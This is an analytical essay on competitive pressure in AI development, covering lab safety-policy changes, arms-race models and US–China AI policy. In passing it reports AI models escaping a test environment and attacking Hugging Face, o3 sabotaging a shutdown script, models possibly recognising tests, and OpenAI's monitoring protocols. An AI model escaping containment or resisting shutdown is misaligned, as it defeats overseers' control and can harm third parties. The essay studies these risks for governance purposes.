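OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, then GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 nearly 15 months after Claude 3 Opus, then three updates to Opus between August 2025 and February 2026. Google has kept a steadier pace, releasing a new whole-numbered version of Gemini about once a year since December 2023.

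Version numbers exaggerate the change, because OpenAI released several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the later updates were smaller steps. Still, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, says that the company could deploy better models "more often than ever". OpenAI gave the technical reason that advances in reasoning could bring new capabilities with less training than before. Even a company without rivals might release more often if each improvement took less work.

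Testing time is harder to establish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models, down from months. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an article in The Decoder, also mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI was automating much of the testing. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. Automated tests can get through more cases in a day than people could in weeks, so a shorter testing period need not mean less testing. But these tests cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and experts need time to find new ones.

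In October 2024, Anthropic also made its full assessments less frequent, extending the usual interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a broad risk report every three to six months rather than with each release, so one report can cover two or three releases, although a significantly more capable model requires its own analysis. Testing less often is a reasonable way to get deeper tests, but the change also shows how hard it is for safety staff to keep up with a company that updates its models every few months.

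### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In its framework of 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

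The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. A terrorist needs only one unprotected model, so if a rival has already released one, a second adds fairly little to the risk. But each company's model could escape human control separately, so a second careless developer adds another source of danger and can't justify its carelessness by pointing to the first.

OpenAI still used this framework to assess its Astra model in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, though it had announced a revision two weeks earlier. OpenAI also has a policy for models covered by the EU's AI Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not replace the older framework.

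Anthropic changed a more basic promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks acceptable.

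Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

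The current version is 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 and still listed on Anthropic's policy page (2026) in December. It includes commitments that depend on what competitors do. These apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic puts a model in this category if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

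| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
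| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

A race is most dangerous in the situation described in the last row, where Anthropic has kept its freedom to continue. The first row will seldom apply while leads last only months. These commitments may matter soon. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which comes close to the definition of a highly capable model. The Financial Times reported on 19 November, just before Anthropic went public, that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

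Version 3.0 is the clearest case of a developer loosening a safety rule because of rivals, since Anthropic gave that reason itself. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic changed the rule before any careless rival had forced it to, writing that the situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

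Competition wasn't the only reason for the changes. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated them, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. Anthropic had already removed some exact rules in 2024, including a sixfold safety margin in its tests, because it considered the science of testing too immature to support them. But immature science is at least as good a reason to widen a safety margin as to remove it. Mowshowitz treats the v3 changes as a question of trust, because one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

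### Delays, disclosures and secrets

Developers have also slowed down when doing so put them at a real disadvantage. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

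Eleven days later, OpenAI described the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. New monitoring software inspects a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers.

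An accident a few weeks earlier had prompted much of this. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. The accident shows that OpenAI's precautions were too light, but not that competition was the reason, since a company without rivals can also misjudge its own models.

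The delay was also short. OpenAI confirmed Astra's critical rating on 1 September, and by October Chandra and colleagues had published their physics results for GPT-6 Astra. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August some training of Astra continued under new controls while many other tasks waited. This may satisfy the rule's wording, but it means OpenAI was working out the standard while it trained the model.

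Anthropic's main concession to caution in 2026 was disclosure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then lists ways the argument could fail. One is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If Anthropic concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must explain how it compares with them. If that reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the report.

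Secrecy is the weakest of the five signs. OpenAI announced its model's most alarming ability before release, which a developer trying to hide a lead would be unlikely to do. Both companies conceal their training methods, but so would any business with valuable techniques. Anthropic may also remove sensitive passages from the public version of its risk reports, and since July it has been required to show the full text to only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. The public has even less information about unreleased models. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the public could not have known that it was dangerous.

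Outsiders can also disagree about seemingly simple facts, such as what a company has done. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before a stock market listing, but it denied disbanding the team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, no one disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Whether this is less safe depends on how well they work together, which outsiders can't judge from an organisation chart.

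### Can safety spread through competition?

Dario Amodei argues that competition can also make developers safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". He means competition over responsible practices, not a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

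This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, but there is some independent evidence that practices spread between rivals. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. GovAI says that such frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which can bind companies that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily.

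The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little. A company can publish a new kind of report without losing a customer, but a six-month delay might lose it many. Anthropic's own commitment to copy better safety measures covers only those it could adopt at similar or lower cost than its competitor, and does not require it to wait. Weaker rules can spread the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to respond to a careless rival, and ten months later Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise, though there is no evidence that one caused the other.

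Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic can hardly know which effect is larger, because nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic in it. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things. He also thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

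In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf rejects the idea that companies should set their own pace. He was replying to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress and warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Karpf agrees about the incentives and grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

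Amodei had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's main reply is that banks accept supervisors because governments require them to, and that evaluators without legal powers would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also expects the pay gap to undermine evaluators, because someone who does similar work for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at the company.

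The pay argument is a prediction, and Amodei and Karpf disagree less about legislation than Karpf's title implies, because Amodei's essays ask governments to make evaluators compulsory. But the record on voluntary restraint supports Karpf. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and it needed no outsider's consent to do so. A company may have good reasons to revise its own rules, but outsiders can't safely rely on rules that it can revise whenever competition makes them hard to keep.

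### Profit and the prospect of superhuman AI

Nobody can say precisely how much of this pressure comes from ordinary profit-seeking and how much from the prospect of AI that surpasses the best humans. It helps to ask what developers would do if they expected AI never to surpass a typical professional.

Developers would probably still spend enormous sums even if AI couldn't surpass the best humans. Karpf mentions Anthropic's estimate of a potential market worth $30 trillion, which is about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output and far more than anyone spends on software. To earn that much, AI would have to do a large share of the world's paid work. It wouldn't have to outperform the best workers, because millions of cheap copies of an average accountant or programmer would be worth a fortune.

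Frequent releases and short tests also fit this explanation. The reports of shorter testing at OpenAI date from April 2025, and even six months later the best agent failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Customers were already choosing between models of similar quality, and that alone gave each company a reason to release quickly. Karpf describes the contest as a fight for market share and investors' cash.

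The changes to safety rules are harder to explain by sales alone. Anthropic's competitor commitments apply to AI that could replace its own researchers, who are among the best in the field. OpenAI would class a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as critical. Besides losing customers, a developer fears that a rival that reached these levels first might improve its AI too fast for anyone to catch up. Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, a motive that has little to do with revenue. Profit still matters, since a company that paused alone would lose income as well as influence.

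On this evidence, ordinary profit-seeking accounts for most of the spending and the pace of releases, while the prospect of superhuman AI contributed more to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise. The same prospect has also made developers more cautious. OpenAI's August slowdown followed evidence that Astra could find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In OpenAI's 30 November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman praise commercial competition for driving progress but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

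## How states respond to each other's AI

A state that falls behind a rival in AI may fear for its survival, and no higher authority can protect it or hold its rival to a promise. Two governments can therefore build up AI against each other even if both would prefer that neither had it. Competition between companies is different, because a company that falls behind loses customers, and a government can bind both companies with the same law.

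### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) compares states with householders. People can make themselves safer by putting bars on their windows, which disadvantages only burglars. States have fewer such options, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe.

Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid the German coast and cut Germany off from its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, did not see the British navy as a threat to Germany. If the German fleet became superior, he wrote, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British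 often overlooked that they could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can offset a rival's new forces with a smaller increase of its own. For example, if one side adds 100 units and each response is half the previous increase, the later increases are 50, 25 and so on, and the combined build-up approaches 200 units. If attack has the advantage, each response has to be larger than the last.

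A state's response also depends on whether it can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and with AI it often can't. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. American companies can use that ability to repair software, but a foreign government has to consider that American spies could use it to break in.

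Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack or defence overall, but a mistaken belief that it favours attack can do as much harm as a correct one. Before 1914, most European leaders thought attack had the advantage, because Bismarck's wars had been quick and cheap. They armed heavily and felt pressure to strike first. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Had the leaders known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

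A state can respond more calmly if it could survive being wrong about its rival. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Its advocates replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who write about AI disagree in the same way about whether a state can safely wait and see, depending on whether they expect nuclear deterrence to withstand a rival's lead.

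### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to describe arms races mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the levels of arms in two countries, his model is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. In the first equation, k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures the "fatigue" its own arms cause, such as their burden on the budget. The last term, g, is "grievance", the hostility that would exist even if the rival had no arms. In the second equation, l, b and h have the same meanings for the other country.

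Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = 1 and g = 10, and both start with no arms. The table shows how many units of arms each country has over time, for a weak and a strong reaction.

| Years | Weak reaction (k = 0.5) | Strong reaction (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,680 |

In the weak case, the build-up settles at g/(a − k), which is 10/0.5 = 20. In the strong case, fear adds arms faster than fatigue removes them, so the build-up never settles. If the countries differ, it settles only when ab is greater than kl.

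The level also rises steeply as the reaction approaches the critical value. Two countries with k = 0.9 settle at 100 units each, and with k = 0.95 they settle at 200. A small increase in fear can therefore double the level of arms, and the build-up still ends, though an observer who saw the increase might suspect a runaway race.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. For instance, with a = 1 and k = 0.6, two countries settle at 25 units each. If a third country joins and each reacts to both of the others, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds a, so none of them settles.

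Slow reactions can have the same effect. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* that each country responds to arms levels after a delay. By their formula, the weak case above becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 1.05 years. Arms then swing up and down by growing amounts instead of settling at 20. At k = 0.9 the limit is about 10 months, so countries that react more strongly must react sooner to keep arms levels stable.

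Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. Their mathematics doesn't fully support that conclusion, because large swings in armaments aren't the same as war and governments can change how they respond. But slow reactions are still a concern with AI, since a military may take years to buy equipment in response to models that a developer replaces within months.

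Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and the evidence for them is mixed. He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as his unstable case predicts. Smith points out that arms manufacturers lobbying their own governments could produce the same growth without either side reacting to the other. India and Pakistan fitted the model fairly well from 1962 until about the time they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but not after that. Most reviews of such studies find little evidence of stable equations of this kind.

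### What superhuman AI could change

The equations still help separate the ways AI could intensify a rivalry. The most obvious way is by raising k, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival. A government that thinks a rival's next AI model could be used to disarm it will respond more strongly than one that expects a slightly better drone.

AI could also reduce fatigue, a, because a data centre can serve paying customers as well as the military, so part of the build-up pays for itself. A battleship earns nothing, so every additional ship makes the next one harder to afford. In the weak case above, if a fell from 1 to 0.4, it would be below k and the build-up would never settle, even though neither country had become more fearful. This effect has limits, because investors may lose patience and electricity may run short.

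Doubling the grievance term, g, in the weak case doubles the final level to 40 but doesn't cause a runaway race. Grievance matters more when reactions are strong. Suppose k = 1.2 but the two countries are on good terms, so that g is −10. Their arms shrink to nothing if each starts below 50 units and grow without limit if each starts above 50. Good relations would therefore do more to prevent a race if they came before the build-up.

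Richardson's equations might not apply to self-improving AI. Smith cites the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that the equations stop applying when a technology brings increasing returns, meaning that each addition is worth more than the last. The leader then gets further ahead, and weaker rivals may turn to other methods, such as terrorism. Such a contest can also have more than one stable level of arms, so an agreement might move both sides from a high level to a low one.

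### Battleships, the bomb and the missile gap

The Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. It was faster and much more heavily armed than earlier battleships, and it made all of them obsolete. Britain lost the most because it owned the most older battleships. Germany had little hope of matching the old British fleet, but in 1907 it started building ships of the new type, in which Britain's lead was far smaller.

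In 1909, reports that Germany was secretly speeding up its battleship programme caused a panic in Britain. The Admiralty had asked for six new dreadnoughts and ministers who wanted to save money had offered four, but the government eventually ordered eight. The feared surge in German shipbuilding never came. Britain still had the larger fleet when war broke out in 1914, but it had spent heavily to keep that lead.

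A new training method can devalue older AI models in much the same way. However, existing chips can usually run the new method, while old battleships were of little use in the new contest. A country with more computing power keeps that advantage after a breakthrough, so the breakthrough does not fully erase its lead.

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany to build the first atomic bomb. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never made an effort on the American scale. The Americans didn't know this. In late 1944, their investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because his reason for joining no longer existed, but the work continued, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

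The race to build the atomic bomb had created an organisation that could keep going without a rival. The United States won a nuclear monopoly, but it lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies had obtained key information. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The project went ahead after calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that they could control a superintelligence.

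In the early 1960s, the United States built up its missile force against Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs showed the following year that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but Kennedy's government still ordered about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then spent years catching up.

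In Richardson's equations, overestimating a rival's arms has the same effect as reacting to them more strongly. If each country in the weak case thinks the other has 2.4 times as many arms as it does, both behave as if k were 1.2, and the build-up never settles. If only one country makes this mistake, the build-up settles, but at 55 units for the mistaken country and 37.5 for its rival, instead of 20 each.

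Photographs could correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap because missiles are large and stand in the open. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Satellite images can show a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it, which also affect how capable the AI is. A mistaken belief in an AI gap could therefore last longer than the one about missiles did.

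### Most technologies are not races

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent for AI. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it did not let America dominate the world, and every developed country now has it. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, and there was no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had somewhat less stealthy planes. Alexander thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind still has AI, just a worse version.

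His exception is a very fast intelligence explosion, in which a six-month lead becomes an overwhelming technological advantage overnight. But he thinks nobody would have time to correct such an AI's goals at one level of ability before it reached the next, so the country that built it would probably lose control of it. He therefore accuses some people of contradicting themselves when they say that AI is too ordinary a technology to need much safety work, and also that safety work would make America lose a race that only an extraordinary technology could make decisive.

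That is a good answer to anyone who holds both views, but it leaves open an intermediate case, which Alexander briefly grants, where a modest lead could decide a badly timed war. Motor vehicles show how this can happen. In the Second World War, the German army still relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, while its American opponents had plenty of trucks. A German, Karl Benz, had built one of the first cars, but Germany had a smaller motor industry and too little oil. If AI follows this pattern, being able to build and power the machines that use it will matter more than inventing the best model.

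### What the United States is doing

The Trump administration describes AI as a race and called its July 2025 policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan aims to speed up innovation, remove regulations that slow developers down, build data centres and power plants, and export American AI to allies.

The policy had taken shape earlier that year. In February, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In May, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden administration rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect.

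Dodge and Hochberg, who want a much harder line against China, complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice and doesn't discuss what Beijing wants to achieve with AI. This suggests that the word "race" served other purposes in the plan, such as arguing for less regulation at home.

The Pentagon puts more emphasis on military speed. Pete Hegseth judged slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and his January 2026 strategy called for the military to be using the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find faults that matter only in combat. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Ukraine's success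 with drones would be reason enough to create such a command, so the decision doesn't prove that the Pentagon is responding to China.

American chip controls target China, but Washington has applied them inconsistently. In 2022 it banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed a less powerful chip, the H800, that it could still sell there, and DeepSeek used H800s to train its models. The government later banned the H800 too, but then allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

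Supporters of the sales say that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would make the sales another way of competing. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) offers some support for this. It found that engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek's success also noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. But a government that believed superintelligence was near, and that coming second would be fatal, would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up.

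### What China is doing

China's main AI policy focuses on adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan aims for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it sets no target date for AGI. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. Rapley reports that China has pressed employers to slow job losses and has set up a formal system of AI regulation, which it offers as a model to countries that buy its AI.

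A country can focus on adopting AI and still be unwilling to slow its development. According to Rapley, the Chinese authorities say that Americans are welcome to slow down one of their own AI systems if they fear it will break free, but Beijing does not intend to slow its own progress for that reason. Chinese officials may consider this position reasonable because their developers are behind, but it gives American officials little reason to expect China to match a pause.

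Developments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that Chinese aims are widening. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The group breached about four of them. Wu's remark shows one company's goal, and the spying shows that the state will use whatever AI it can get, but neither shows that the government has a programme to build superintelligence.

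China's draft export controls are better evidence of a change in state policy. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. They must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

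Rendall and colleagues had cited the lack of the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race as one reason to doubt that an AI race was under way. The draft would add some such controls, but it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. A state racing to superintelligence would probably not give its developers this much freedom to publish.

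Dodge and Hochberg see Chinese diplomacy as part of the contest over AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a plan for international governance. They think Beijing wants rules that Americans would obey and Chinese developers would ignore, so that China could catch up. They cite Soviet cheating on arms control and China's record on trade agreements. This evidence is a reason to insist on verifying compliance, but it doesn't show that the offer is insincere, because a country that is behind in AI would gain from mutual limits even if it meant to keep them.

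Adoption remains the better description of Chinese state policy, although some leading Chinese companies openly have more ambitious goals. This judgement rests on public statements and visible spending, so it could miss a secret programme, which might leave few traces until its developers needed a very large amount of computing power.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no one is racing, because it can hinder cooperation between states and encourage developers to cut corners. In a later chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology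 companies. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier interest groups that had privileged information about a foreign threat and a reason to exaggerate it.

Liu and Widder describe how talk of an AI race could create one. Officials claim there is a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these measures as evidence of the race to justify more. To study this, they compared how government texts and online discussions in both countries treated DeepSeek in the months after it released R1.

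American and Chinese officials drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's use of Nvidia's H800 chips. A US House committee report treated the chips as a leak in the export controls, which implied that the controls should be tighter. An article on the website of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that such controls could hold China back, and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Each interpretation supported a policy that would confirm the other side's fears. The public was often less interested in the contest, and people on the American site Reddit mostly linked the chips to Nvidia's share price.

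This is good evidence of how officials interpret events, but it can't show that talk of a race caused the policies. R1 was an impressive model and might have alarmed US officials even if nobody had spoken of a race. The controls also didn't tighten steadily, as we would expect in a self-reinforcing cycle. The United States later allowed sales of the H200, which suggests that commercial interests can interrupt the cycle.

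Vague language makes misunderstanding more likely. Since September 2026 the US administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence". When an American official promises to lead in superintelligence, Chinese analysts can't easily tell whether the official means better office software or machines that could disarm their country. Cautious analysts will guess high when they have to estimate Richardson's y from speeches.

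### The case for keeping a democratic lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead can accept that talk of a race is dangerous and still argue that losing would be worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects got ahead, he writes, they would take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if their AI stayed under control, he adds, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

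Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead gives a country time for safety work. With a lead of a year rather than a week, it could spend some of that time on alignment and still finish first. He also wanted the United States to use its position to negotiate international safety rules. This is the best safety argument for speed, but it requires the leader to stop accelerating at some point. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

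Dodge and Hochberg argue that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to preserve American superiority, because China would cheat on any agreement. They also want strict restrictions on chips, software and the movement of skilled people, and cite estimates that the West's control of key supplies could last five to ten years. This weakens their case for maximum speed, since restrictions that slow China down would let the United States keep its lead while developing AI more carefully. They mention an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but they don't explain how going faster would reduce that danger.

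*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it has to lead in. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. A lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as being able to disable American weapons through cyberattacks that American systems can't detect. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes the state will keep control of it.

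A large American lead would give Americans time to be careful, but it could also be dangerous. Bauschard writes that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

Arguments for racing to superintelligence often leave out the possibility that no state builds it. Jervis points out the same omission in a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building after comparing what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

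*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, assumes for the sake of argument, as its opponents do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, the United States would have a reason to race, but China would have an equally strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary.

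They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its project, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem either. If Chinese spies could steal the technology, the United States would lose its lead, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

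If AI could give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals, an accident would also be worse. An AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. It would also have to improve extremely fast to gain that advantage before rivals could respond, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over China, and they could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

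Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would race only if they expected others to, which makes this a stag hunt. How much trust restraint requires depends on the stakes. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50 percent. A state that fears a race enough can therefore hold back even if it distrusts its rival.

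The argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Dodge and Hochberg could reject it, because they value AI for its general contribution to economic and military power. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That was easier to believe when they wrote in December 2024. By late 2026 the same companies were serving ordinary customers and working towards superhuman research ability, often with the same models, so a government that supported a general lead also advanced the work on superintelligence.

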